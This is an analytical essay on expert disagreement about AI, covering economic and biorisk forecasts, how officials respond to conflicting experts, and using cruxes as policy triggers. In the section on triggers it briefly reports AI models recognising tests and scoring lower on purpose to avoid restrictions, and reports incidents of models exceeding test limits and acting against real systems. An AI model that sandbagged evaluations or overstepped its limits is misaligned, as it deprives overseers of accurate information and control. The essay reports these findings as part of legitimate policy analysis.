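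The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, not how widely it is used. Respondents estimated the probability that a panel of experts would choose each scenario as the best match. The groups largely agreed, with average probabilities for the rapid-progress scenario ranging from 12.6% (superforecasters) to 18.1% (the public).

The next table gives the economists' median forecasts, first overall and then assuming rapid progress by 2030.

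| Measure | 2030, overall | 2030, if rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Labor force participation | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment | 5.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% of households | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Workers' share of output | 54.3% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |

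Labor force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, and it was 62.6% in January 2025. People who give up looking leave the labor force and no longer count as unemployed, so participation can fall a lot while unemployment barely rises.

Economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress, yet their overall growth forecast is hardly above the recent average of 2.4%. The two answers are consistent, because they expected growth of 2.0% in the slow scenario and 2.6% in the moderate one:

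0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.140 × 3.3% ≈ 2.5%

Their most common reason was delay. Electricity, cars and personal computers, for example, took decades to raise measured productivity. They also mentioned an aging population, trade wars, and limited supplies of energy and chips.

AI experts expected rapid progress to have larger effects by 2050, with growth of 5.3% and unemployment of 8%. Even so, no group's median was close to the 30% growth that some researchers have discussed.

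Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in participation in the rapid scenario, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. They base this on the economists' median forecasts for 2050, which are 55% in the rapid scenario and 59.2% in the slow one. This assumes that AI displaces almost no workers in the slow scenario, even though AI there can do half of all one-day freelance programming jobs. The researchers acknowledge that worlds with rapid progress may also differ from the others in ways unrelated to AI.

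### Is the dispute about AI or about economics?

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, Cunningham (2025) compared published forecasts and concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". Karger and colleagues surveyed economists and reached the opposite conclusion.

| Forecast | Economists' own uncertainty | Disagreement about effects | Disagreement about progress |
|---|---|---|---|
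| Growth, 2030 | 83.6% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| Growth, 2050 | 80.3% | 19.4% | 0.3% |
| Participation, 2030 | 88.2% | 11.6% | 0.2% |
| Participation, 2050 | 60.2% | 39.7% | 0.2% |
| Unemployment, 2050 | 74.6% | 25.3% | 0.1% |
| Wealth of richest 10%, 2050 | 80.8% | 19.0% | 0.1% |

The figures in the last column are tiny even though economists disagree about AI progress. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario a chance of 16.8% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. But the study's results imply that average growth in 2030 is only about one percentage point higher with rapid progress than without it, compared with five points in the invented example. That difference is too small for disagreement about progress to change the growth forecasts much.

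This may explain part of the conflict with Cunningham. Published forecasts come from people who assume very different kinds of AI, some of which would transform the economy. Karger and colleagues accept that their sample may have missed people with the most extreme views on AI progress.

The method also favors the researchers' conclusion in two ways, though neither is enough to overturn it. First, they collected full distributions only for the overall forecast and the rapid scenario, so they had to combine the slow and moderate scenarios. Disagreement about which of those two will happen therefore counts as disagreement about effects. A rough calculation from the economists' medians suggests that counting it as disagreement about scenarios instead would add about 1.5 percentage points to the 0.3%. Second, the method treats A and B's dispute unequally. Applying the scenario probabilities before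 squaring would reduce the 16.1% to between 10% and 15%.

The 16.1% labelled "disagreement about effects" also may not all be about the effects of AI. About two-thirds of it arises in the slow and moderate scenarios, where economists may be disagreeing about immigration or trade as much as about AI.

Another problem is that two steps in the analysis may hide some of the influence of disagreement about progress, and the size of this effect is harder to estimate. First, the researchers removed between 11% and 21% of economists' answers, depending on the question, because the overall range was too narrow to be consistent with the answers about rapid progress. Economists who consider rapid progress likely and very disruptive are the most likely to have their answers removed for this reason. Second, the researchers capped growth at 10% in the fitted distributions.

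Results from LEAP, the large AI panel, support the main finding. In a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, the median LEAP economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the median in the main study, but the two samples' economic forecasts were similar.

### Agreement on forecasts without agreement on policy

Respondents also said whether the United States should adopt six policies, with at most minor alterations.

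| Policy | Economists in favor | Public in favor |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining for displaced workers | 71.8% | 78.5% |
| More generous unemployment insurance | 62.3% | 64.0% |
| A "Manhattan Project" for AI, costing 0.4% of GDP a year | 55.8% | 44.6% |
| Universal basic income of $1,000 a month | 37.4% | 47.9% |
| A tax on heavy users of electricity for AI | 30.5% | 55.2% |
| A guaranteed federal job | 13.7% | 57.1% |

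The public was four times as likely as economists to support a job guarantee, although the two groups' forecasts of growth and participation were similar. Economists expected the guarantee to raise participation more than any other policy on the list, so their opposition must come from something these forecasts don't measure, such as its cost or their view of what government should do. Agreeing more about AI's effects would probably not settle this dispute.

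The survey asked about support for policies without specifying a scenario. An economist who opposes a basic income today might favor one if AI surpassed people at most tasks, and some respondents wrote that rapid progress would make such policies inevitable. Asking about support separately for each scenario would show which policy disputes depend on forecasts about AI.

### Biological risk: a condition that had already come true

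*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of people causing, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic that kills more than 100,000. The median expert put the risk for 2028 at 0.3%, and at 1.5% on the assumption that AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

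Most respondents expected AI to reach that threshold after 2030. When the researchers checked with the testing group SecureBio, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025.

The study also asked how safeguards would change the forecast. The abstract reports that it fell to 0.4% if AI companies adopted safeguards and the law required screening of orders for synthetic DNA. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, that fall started from 1.25%, not 1.5%. The 1.25% was the median for a different scenario, in which AI gave half of non-experts a dangerous laboratory skill, so these figures don't show how far safeguards would reduce the risk in the scenario that came true.

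The 1.5% may also not be experts' current estimate of the risk, because they gave it when asked to suppose that AI would reach the threshold in early 2026. Someone who gave both median answers, 0.3% without this condition and 1.5% with it, could have thought the condition at most 20% likely, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. The condition would have surprised such a person and suggested that AI was advancing faster in general, which may explain part of the increase.

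After the result was public, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* They asked about a slightly broader outcome, which also included outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. The median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. These were not the same respondents, and some may not have known about the test result, but their median is a reason to doubt that experts raise their forecasts fivefold when such a condition is met.

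The same people then learned the results of a trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with or without AI. The median forecast had been that 27% of those with AI would complete the core tasks. Only 5% did, compared with 7% of those without it. Of the 65 respondents who answered again, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 kept it and nine raised it, which brought the median forecast down to 0.2%. Their median forecast would be 0.7% if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful.

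Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on a written test and overestimated how much it would help with laboratory work. A scenario defined by a test score can therefore occur without the practical ability that made it seem alarming.

### Different worlds under one label

The economic scenarios have a similar weakness because each combines many abilities, from writing novels to unloading dishwashers. Karger and colleagues told respondents to expect uneven progress and choose the scenario that fit best. Respondents who departed from the descriptions usually imagined faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. If one economist pictures capable robots in every factory and another pictures only software, they will forecast different growth, and the decomposition will count this as disagreement about effects. The researchers think the problem is small because the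 written explanations followed a consistent pattern.

The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, so one respondent can imagine AI that barely qualifies while another imagines AI that goes far beyond it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary for general readers, reports that some of the respondents with the highest growth forecasts doubted that American GDP would still be a relevant measure in such a world, and that a few thought the United States might no longer exist. An average of their forecasts and those of someone who imagines a busier version of today's economy is hard to interpret.

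The medians also don't show whether respondents worked through the rapid-progress scenario or only adjusted their usual forecasts by a point. The survey displayed historical data prominently, and Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have stayed too close to it. Delays in adopting electricity are good evidence about ordinary technologies, but weaker evidence about machines that can do research and build things themselves. Economists who relied on such delays may still be right, since energy shortages and regulation would also slow down a very capable AI. One superforecaster who took part had expected to predict more impact than the average participant, but writes in *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* of being "shocked by the extent of the disagreement".

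Researchers could test for anchoring by showing the historical charts to a random half of the respondents. They could also ask about software and robots separately and, before asking for any numbers, have each person describe the world they picture in a few sentences. In the study of the two camps on AI risk, some conditional forecasts changed a lot when people thought about them for longer, so researchers might learn more by using the survey's eight hours for fewer questions.

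## How decision-makers respond to divided expert judgment

An official who sees that experts disagree may learn something from the disagreement or trust the experts less. Most research on these reactions uses students or members of the public. The main exceptions are an experiment with climate negotiators and two surveys of insurance professionals.

### Negotiators at the Paris climate conference

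*COP21 climate negotiators’ responses to climate model forecasts* (Bosetti, Weber and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with 217 policymakers at the 2015 conference, including eight heads of delegations. Assuming that countries would carry out their emissions pledges, the policymakers gave the probability that the planet would warm by less than 2°C, 2 to 3°C, 3 to 4°C or more than 4°C by 2100. The median probability for less than 2°C was 8%.

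The interviewer then described a future in which global emissions stayed roughly constant and showed what 30 climate models forecast for it. Each policymaker saw one of three charts, chosen at random:

- a box covering the middle 90% of the forecasts, with a line at the mean
- the same box, with a dot for each model outside it
- the same box, with a dot for every model

The policymakers then gave their four probabilities for this future again. About 19% adopted the models' forecasts almost exactly and 61% moved toward them, but overall the new answers stayed closer to the policymakers' earlier beliefs than to the forecasts.

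The chart with a dot for every model reduced this inertia. Compared with the plain box, it made an answer about 16 percentage points more likely to move toward the models. It helped in every temperature range except the highest. Showing only the outlying models made no difference. The result is fairly fragile, because the advantage was not statistically significant when the researchers compared each person's whole set of probabilities with the models'.

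The researchers repeated the experiment with business students who had spent months preparing to play delegates in a simulated negotiation. The analysis covers 113 students, although the paper's main text mentions 140. The students began with beliefs similar to the policymakers' but moved further toward the models, and the choice of chart had no effect on them. A trial with students alone would have missed the benefit of the extra dots and overestimated how much policymakers would learn.

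Policymakers were more confident than students in their first answers. Negotiators also ended up further from the models than other policymakers did. Bosetti and colleagues suggest negotiators may have been reluctant to give probabilities that departed from their country's position. Some of this caution could also be reasonable, since people who know the controversies about climate models have reason to give the models less weight.

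The experiment measured beliefs, not decisions. The dots on the chart showed that models differ, but the chart didn't sort them into camps or explain why they differ. Only 18% of the policymakers gave four probabilities that added up to 100%, so the researchers had to rescale the rest. Officials who find this difficult may also struggle with a conditional tree, which requires combining several probabilities in a row.

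### Agreed vagueness or precise disagreement

Two experts can share the same uncertainty, both putting a probability between 30% and 70%, or they can disagree, one saying 30% and the other 70%. In *Conflict aversion*, Smithson (1999) compared reactions to these two situations in three studies. People generally preferred the agreed range, a tendency he calls conflict aversion, and considered the disagreeing sources less credible. He suggests that disagreement makes people suspicious of the sources and forces people to disagree with at least one of them.

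The preference depended on what was at stake. When the possible outcome was bad, people split almost evenly between sources that agreed but were vague and sources that conflicted. When a bad outcome was likely, they preferred conflicting sources, perhaps because one source offered some hope. But in all these situations they rated sources that disagreed as less credible. A report that shows experts disagreeing about AI catastrophe could therefore make them seem somewhat less credible, even to readers who don't mind seeing the disagreement.

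Conflict aversion may also depend on seeing conflicting and vague estimates side by side. *Preference Reversal in Informationally-Conflicted Decisions* (Dan, Sanghvi and Levy, 2023) describes a task in which people choose between a sure $5 and a lottery that pays up to $120. For some lotteries, two sources give different chances of winning, such as 25% and 75%. For others, the chance is given only as a range, such as 25% to 75%. *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information* reports that people treated the two kinds of lottery alike when the alternative was a sure payment. They showed an overwhelming aversion to conflict only when choosing directly between a conflicting lottery and a vague one. Officials normally receive one version of a report, so this result suggests that the aversion may matter less in practice.

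In the first experiment of *Conflictive Uncertainty* (Zhu, Shou and colleagues, 2025), 100 American and British adults considered choices such as whether to buy a new medicine or a stock. One group read that two bloggers both put the chance of success between 30% and 70%, and the other group read that one blogger put it at 30% and the other at 70%. Those who read the conflicting figures considered the bloggers less credible and had a weaker preference for the option, even though nobody saw both versions. In a later experiment, restoring the sources' credibility reduced the effect on preference.

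This suggests a report should explain why competent people disagree, for example by printing each camp's reasons. However, readers may trust two bloggers much less to begin with than they trust an expert panel, so the result may not apply to panels.

### How insurers price disagreement

*Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues, 2011) tested 80 American insurance professionals, most of them actuaries. Participants imagined insuring homes against a fire, flood or hurricane that would cost the insurer $100,000 per home. Two modeling firms estimated the annual chance of this damage. Each participant priced three of the nine combinations of hazard and advice. The table shows the geometric mean premium for a one-year contract, excluding administrative costs.

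| Hazard | Both firms say 1% | Both say 0.5% to 2% | One says 0.5%, the other 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | $1,137 | $1,614 | $1,479 |
| Flood | $1,342 | $1,620 | $1,758 |
| Hurricane | $1,369 | $1,549 | $1,765 |
| All three | $1,281 | $1,596 | $1,668 |

Overall, insurers charged 25% more when the firms agreed on a range than when the firms agreed on 1%, and 30% more when the firms disagreed. The difference between premiums for the agreed range and for disagreement could be due to chance (p = 0.45). Insurers charged significantly less for disagreement than for the agreed range when the hazard was fire, and more, though not significantly, when it was floods or hurricanes.

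Cabantous and colleagues conclude that insurers dislike uncertain probabilities, but simple averaging could explain much of the increase in premiums. The geometric mean of 0.5% and 2% is 1%, but the arithmetic mean is 1.25%, which raises the expected loss from $1,000 to $1,250. An insurer who used the arithmetic mean and added the usual margin would charge 25% more even without disliking uncertainty.

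The paper's adjustment for this uses an expected loss of $1,125 instead of the correct $1,250. With the correct figure, average premiums exceed the expected loss by 28% when experts agree on 1% or on a range, and by 33% when they disagree. The median premiums for the three cases, $1,000, $1,500 and $1,925 respectively, still suggest some aversion, especially to disagreement.

The effect of disagreement on trust depended on the hazard. For fire, every insurer who saw the firms agree on 1% considered them competent, compared with 60% of those who saw them disagree. For hurricanes, the figures were 66% and 69%. Among the insurers, 52% found something unusual about two firms giving exactly the same hurricane probability, compared with 15% for fire. Insurers have plenty of data on house fires but know that hurricane models differ. These comparisons are rough because each combination had only 25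 to 29 answers, but they suggest that professionals accept disagreement where they expect it. Forecasts of AI risk are probably more like hurricane forecasts in this respect.

An earlier survey of 78 French actuaries, *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance* (2007), also found higher premiums when the probability of a loss was uncertain. Cabantous and colleagues cite it as consistent with conflict aversion.

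A decision-maker who wants to treat disagreement and vagueness differently cannot do so with a pooled estimate. Gajdos and Vergnaud (2009), in *Decisions with conflicting and imprecise information*, propose a rule that keeps them separate. As Smithson (2015) describes it in *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict*, the decision-maker moves conflicting estimates partway toward their average and shrinks a range the experts agree on partway toward its midpoint, and the two adjustments can differ in size. The rule builds on an approach that judges each option by its worst case.

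Suppose a cautious insurer keeps 80% of the gap between conflicting estimates but only 50% of the width of an agreed range. With the numbers from the insurance study, the highest probabilities left are

Disagreement: 1.25% + 0.80 × 0.75% = 1.85%

Agreed range: 1.25% + 0.50 × 0.75% ≈ 1.63%

An insurer who received only the pooled 1.25% would have to treat the two cases alike.

### Which experts do readers believe?

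van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, asked how a critic's background affects trust in the scientist under criticism. They tested 105 students, 110 people online and 105 members of the Australian public. Participants read short news articles in which a scientist made a claim and someone else called it debatable. The critic either worked in the relevant field or didn't, and either had a vested interest or didn't.

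All three groups trusted the scientist more when the critic came from another field, by 0.39 standard deviations among students. Vested interests affected the students' trust much less (0.15) and hardly affected the other two groups' trust, even though one critic worked for a maker of weight-loss pills. A report that lists its experts' employers therefore can't assume that readers will take them into account. The study doesn't show how much disagreement itself reduces trust, because every article included a critic.

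van Antwerpen and colleagues also summarize surveys on how people explain scientific disputes. People with less education more often blamed incompetence, while those with more education tended to mention complexity, chance or bias. Officials are usually well educated, so they may be more likely to suspect experts of bias than of incompetence.

Baillon et al. (2012) found that when sources conflict, people give extra weight to those who express certainty. A report on two camps could therefore lead readers to favor whichever camp gives narrower ranges, even though experts' ranges are usually too narrow.

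Readers can also choose the camp that already agrees with them. A research review described by the University of Illinois found that people picked information supporting their own view 67% of the time. According to Live Science's *People Unsure of Beliefs Are More Close-Minded*, people who were less confident in their beliefs were less willing to look at opposing views. These studies measured what people chose to read, not whose advice they would follow.

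*Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* reports experiments in which participants chose between an adviser who often agreed with them and one who was more often right. In two experiments, with 64 and 29 participants, people got no feedback on the answers and showed no overall preference. Some always chose the agreeable adviser and others the accurate one. When 31 other participants got feedback, they chose the accurate adviser 83% of the time.

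Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to be useful. Reporting each camp's accuracy on shorter-term questions instead would give readers little help in choosing a side, because in the existential risk tournament that accuracy had almost no correlation with people's long-term forecasts.

Other readers may average the camps' forecasts on their own. Smithson's 2015 paper reanalyzes a survey in 24 countries about phrases such as "very likely" in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Members of the public gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability each phrase meant. About three-quarters of the best estimates were within five points of the middle of the person's own range. Someone who took the middle of two camps' forecasts of 0.12% and 20% would arrive at about 10%, the pooled figure that neither camp believes.

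### Sea-level projections in practice

Coastal planners have worked for decades with science that is divided about future sea level. Much of the disagreement concerns how quickly the ice sheets, especially in West Antarctica, could break up. Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2023), in *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*, trace how the IPCC has presented this disagreement and how regional assessments handled it. They have all worked with the IPCC, so they are partly reviewing their own side's choices.

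In its 2013 report, the IPCC gave a "likely" range for sea-level rise, meaning a range with a probability of about two-thirds. It added that a collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could raise the sea by up to several tenths of a meter more. Kopp and colleagues examined five regional assessments that used these numbers and had no IPCC author on their teams. Four teams interpreted the likely range as having a 90% probability, one interpreted it as 66% to 100%, and none used the intended meaning. Four made some allowance for extra Antarctic ice loss, but only one cited the IPCC's warning as the reason.

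The report's main tables had included the warning, but only as a sentence. In 2021, the IPCC quantified the disputed processes by producing several complete probability distributions for future sea level, each with a different treatment of the ice sheets. It had "medium confidence" in the distributions based on two large groups of ice-sheet models, but only "low confidence" in a wider set that added a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse and a study based on expert elicitation.

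The authors summarized each set with a "probability box", which covers the range of values that the distributions give for each percentile. In an invented example, the middle two-thirds of one distribution runs from 0.4 to 0.8 meters and that of another from 0.6 to 1.6 meters, so the box runs from 0.4 to 1.6 meters. Its width shows how much the methods disagree, and nobody has to weight the methods.

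Different methods of projecting sea-level rise can give ranges that don't overlap. For 2300 with very high emissions, the ice-cliff model projects 9.5 to 16.2 meters, while the other methods project 1.7 to 6.3 meters. An average of the two would probably fall in the gap between these ranges.

The IPCC's 2021 summary for policymakers shows the disputed processes as a dashed curve labeled "low-likelihood, high-impact". The IPCC uses this term both for outcomes with a low probability and for outcomes whose probability is not well known. Kopp and colleagues explain that the second meaning is the important one here, but a policymaker who reads the label in its everyday sense could easily conclude that scientists consider the outcome improbable.

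American states and cities had already tried several ways to present the same disagreement.

| Assessment | How it presented rapid ice loss |
|---|---|
| California, 2017 | An extreme scenario without a probability, beside the probabilistic projections |
| New York City, 2018 | The same approach, with a scenario called "Antarctic Rapid Ice Melt" |
| Maryland | In the text below the main table, which contained only the better-supported projections |
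| New Jersey, 2019 | In the main table, with ranges wide enough to cover both kinds of projection |

An early draft of the Maryland report had both kinds of projection in tables. The report later moved the less certain ones into the text to keep readers from giving the two equal weight. The IPCC's experience in 2013 suggests the opposite danger, that readers will overlook whatever has no numbers in the table.

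California's 2018 guidance simplified further by reproducing the assessment's table and drawing boxes around the columns that planners should use. For projects with low risk aversion, it recommended the level that the sea had a 17% chance of exceeding. For those with extremely high risk aversion, it recommended the extreme scenario. Planners could therefore use the disputed science without first deciding which scientists were right, because they could choose a number based on how much harm a mistake would do. A report on AI camps could give similar advice, such as checking irreversible decisions against the more worried camp's forecast.

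There is little evidence yet on whether the 2021 format works better. A US government task force used the report to lower its highest scenario for 2100 from 2.5 to 2.0 meters. This shows that planners used the new numbers, but it doesn't show whether they understood the confidence labels. Kopp and colleagues leave the format's effect on planning to future research.

### Testing camps, cruxes and trees directly

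None of these studies gave readers a set of camps with their reasons, a ranked list of cruxes or a conditional tree. The insurers came closest to making a real decision, but their contracts were hypothetical. Investors who react to the Fed's dots risk real money, but the Chicago Fed measured only their reaction to the median.

A direct test could randomly assign officials to receive a pooled forecast, each camp's distribution, or the distributions with a list of cruxes. The officials would choose between several policies, then learn how one crux was resolved and choose again. If the list helps, officials who received it should be more likely than the others to change policy when the answer matters, and less likely when it doesn't. The Paris results suggest testing the officials who will use such reports, because students may react differently.

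## Using camps and cruxes in AI policy

An official who receives two camps' forecasts doesn't always have to decide which camp is right. Sometimes the same action makes sense under both.

### The threshold test

Suppose a safeguard would eliminate a risk, and its cost is a known share of the damage it would prevent. The safeguard is worth buying if the probability of the damage is higher than that share, the threshold for acting. The table applies this test to the two camps on AI risk.

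| Threshold | Concerned camp (20%) | Skeptics (0.12%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | Act | Act |
| 5% | Act | Don't act |
| 30% | Don't act | Don't act |

Only at 5% does the official need to know who is right.

Few safeguards remove a risk entirely. If one costs 0.05% of the damage but removes only a tenth of the risk, the risk needed to justify it rises from 0.05% to 0.5%, and the camps disagree about whether to adopt it. They may also disagree about how well a safeguard works, which sometimes brings their estimates of its benefit closer. A concerned expert who expects a rule to remove 1% of a 20% risk thinks it will prevent 0.2 percentage points of risk. A skeptic who expects the same rule to remove all of a 0.12% risk thinks it will prevent 0.12 points.

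One skeptic in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues applied a threshold of this kind, wanting governments to respond the same way whether the chance of losing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%, because both were far too high. Those figures are close to the two camps' median forecasts for a disaster on that scale, 1% and 32%. Another skeptic said that skeptics also consider a 1% risk high. These are two people's remarks, and the researchers didn't ask every participant which policies they would support.

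People can also agree about a probability and disagree about how much risk is acceptable. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 national security practitioners, most of whom work or have worked for the US government. Respondents were deeply split on how much risk of an AI catastrophe to accept. But of those who both estimated the risk and stated the most they would accept, 61% put the risk at or above their own limit.

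This comparison is useful because respondents don't have to agree on either number. But it doesn't show which safeguards they would pay for, and the sample may not represent the profession. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, supported the survey.

### How official assessments present disagreement

An official needs the camps' numbers to apply the threshold test, but two international AI assessments published in 2026 seldom include them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired one and co-chaired the other.

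Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organizations, for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They write that expert opinion "varies greatly" on the likelihood of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. Some experts consider this implausible, while others think it is likely enough to deserve attention, given its potential severity.

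The assessment traces this dispute to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. Those differences are a good guide to where the cruxes might be, but the assessment doesn't give probabilities, the number of experts on each side, or any specific finding that would change either side's mind. An expert who calls the risk implausible could mean 2% or 0.001%, which could lead to different decisions.

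Bengio and colleagues are more specific about whether AI will speed up AI research. They cite a pilot study in which experts in AI forecasting and superforecasters estimated the probability that as much progress as occurred in the six years from 2018 to 2024 would soon take only two. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Forecasts rose to 18% on the assumption that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. Bengio and colleagues don't specify whose forecasts rose, but presumably it was the superforecasters', since the experts' median was already higher. They report two camps, each camp's forecast and a possible crux, but not how likely the forecasters thought the condition was, so readers can't calculate the crux's value of information.

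Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios for AI progress to 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), ranging from stalled progress to AI that matches people at most or all cognitive work. They consider all four plausible but give no probabilities. Without them, an official can check whether a plan would work in each scenario but can't determine how much to spend on preparing for each one.

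The United Nations set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI in 2025, with a mandate to document "international scientific consensus and disagreements". The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) states that the members broadly agree with its content but need not endorse every point. It doesn't identify the points they disagreed on.

The panel does use one result of the kind described in earlier sections. It cites the survey of economists by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues to put in context published forecasts of AI's economic effects, which range from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a tenfold rise in output. In a footnote, the panel concludes from the survey's variance decomposition that "the debate is about how labour markets absorb AI, not whether AI advances".

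The footnote overstates the finding. The economists did disagree about how fast AI would advance, and most of the variance came from each economist's own uncertainty, not from debate between them. A minister who relied on the footnote might fund research on labor markets and neglect tests of AI progress, which matter more for other risks.

The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). For each disputed risk, it could give the range of forecasts in each camp, explain how the panel chose the experts, and list the observations that would change their minds.

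### From a crux to a trigger

Officials can monitor a crux as an indicator to get early evidence about which camp is right. The indicator becomes a trigger if they also decide in advance what they will do when it reaches a certain level.

A question can be a good crux without being a good trigger for a safeguard. The question of whether evaluators will find that AI models can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown was the best one for narrowing the gap between the two camps. But Blake, the skeptic in the median pair, would put the chance of catastrophe at about 0.2% whatever the answer. Yael, the concerned participant, would put it at 30.5% after a positive answer and 19.4% after a negative one. If the safeguard were to apply once the chance of catastrophe reached 5%, Yael would want it and Blake would reject it either way. The answer could change Yael's decision only if the threshold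 were between 19.4% and 30.5%, and it would hardly ever change Blake's.

The invented pair Alice and Bob could agree on a trigger much more easily. Both would put the chance of extinction at 90% if AI caused an explosion in economic growth, and below 1% if it didn't. They could agree today to adopt the 5% safeguard if the explosion occurs. Alice would lose little by agreeing, because she gives the explosion only a 1% chance. Bob gives it a 44% chance, so he might object that the safeguard could then come too late.

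AI companies already use triggers, in what Bengio and colleagues call "if-then" commitments. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which describe what a company plans to do, such as restricting access, if its models reach certain levels of capability. That year, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic, for example, introduced stricter protections called ASL-3 with Claude Opus 4 in May.

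In these cases, the companies acted before they had proved a danger, because they could not rule one out. This trigger takes effect earlier than the evaluators' question, which requires a positive finding on all three abilities. The drawback is that a company will sometimes add safeguards to a model that didn't need them.

### Vague and late triggers

A vague trigger lets the people who made the commitment decide whether it applies. The UN panel points out that developers set their own risk thresholds, with no standard evaluation or outside verification. A company that delays a release may lose customers to a less cautious rival, so it has a reason to interpret a vague threshold narrowly.

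A precise trigger can still measure the wrong thing. Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Bengio and colleagues note that developers can now improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers questions, so it may become more capable without crossing the threshold. A trigger can also be met without the change it was meant to detect, as with the tree question about deceptive AI, which a paragraph in a technical document was probably enough to resolve.

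Triggers can also come too late, because major laws usually take years to pass while AI improves from month to month. The United Nations panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. The table shows how early a government would have to act, if this growth continued, to have a safeguard in place before AI can complete tasks that take a person 100 hours.

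| Time needed to introduce the safeguard | Trigger if task length doubles every 7 months | Trigger if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 9 hours | 1.6 hours |
| Two months | 82 hours | 71 hours |

If the government drafts the law and trains inspectors in advance, it can wait for much better evidence before it has to act.

A trigger that depends on test results may also fail to work at all. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them. In experiments, some models scored lower than usual on capability tests when told that a high score would lead to restrictions.

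Finally, someone has to be ready to act. Respondents to the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues said that no institution had a mechanism for responding to a warning sign of loss of control. The survey closed on July 15, 2026. In July and August, AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed several incidents in which models went beyond the limits of their tests and acted against real systems. Advocacy groups asked for a federal investigation, members of Congress requested a briefing from OpenAI, and state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. These steps could help establish what happened, but they were not safeguards prepared for such an event.

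### Shared policies despite different forecasts

In April 2025, two groups published widely read and very different accounts of AI's future. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will radically transform the world within a decade, possibly through superintelligence. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts gradual economic growth of the kind earlier technologies brought. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* side calls its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic". It expects that within two to ten years AI will start a cycle of self-improvement that would make their estimates of AI's limits irrelevant.

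The two groups nevertheless published a joint statement in November 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). They agree that alignment is unsolved, that AI systems should not control critical systems, and that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good. They support transparency, auditing and reporting by AI companies. They also want governments to build the capacity to follow what the industry is doing and to watch for secret attempts to have AI rapidly improve itself.

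The threshold test may explain why agreement was possible. Audits and reporting are a small burden compared with the harm of a catastrophe, and they also help with ordinary failures, so even someone who considers a catastrophe very unlikely can find them worthwhile. The list doesn't include a pause in AI development or limits on who may build advanced systems, which would be much more burdensome. The wording also leaves room for later disputes, such as which systems are critical and how strict an audit should be.

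Both sides also agree that strong AGI, if it arrived soon, would not be a normal technology. Part of their dispute is therefore about when it will arrive, and early signs of it could serve as a trigger. According to a commenter in the forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan has said he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. Without a list of tasks and a required success rate, however, the two sides could disagree about whether a given assistant qualified.

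### Are the probabilities good enough for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the main objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a forecaster needs either a record of similar events, as insurers have for car accidents, or a well-tested theory, as astronomers have for asteroid impacts. Neither exists for human extinction caused by AI, so the estimates rest on judgment alone. A good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that a forecaster's judgment is reliable here, because overestimating very rare events may barely lower someone's score in a forecasting tournament. They also argue that a government should not restrict people's freedom because of a number it cannot justify to those who disagree.

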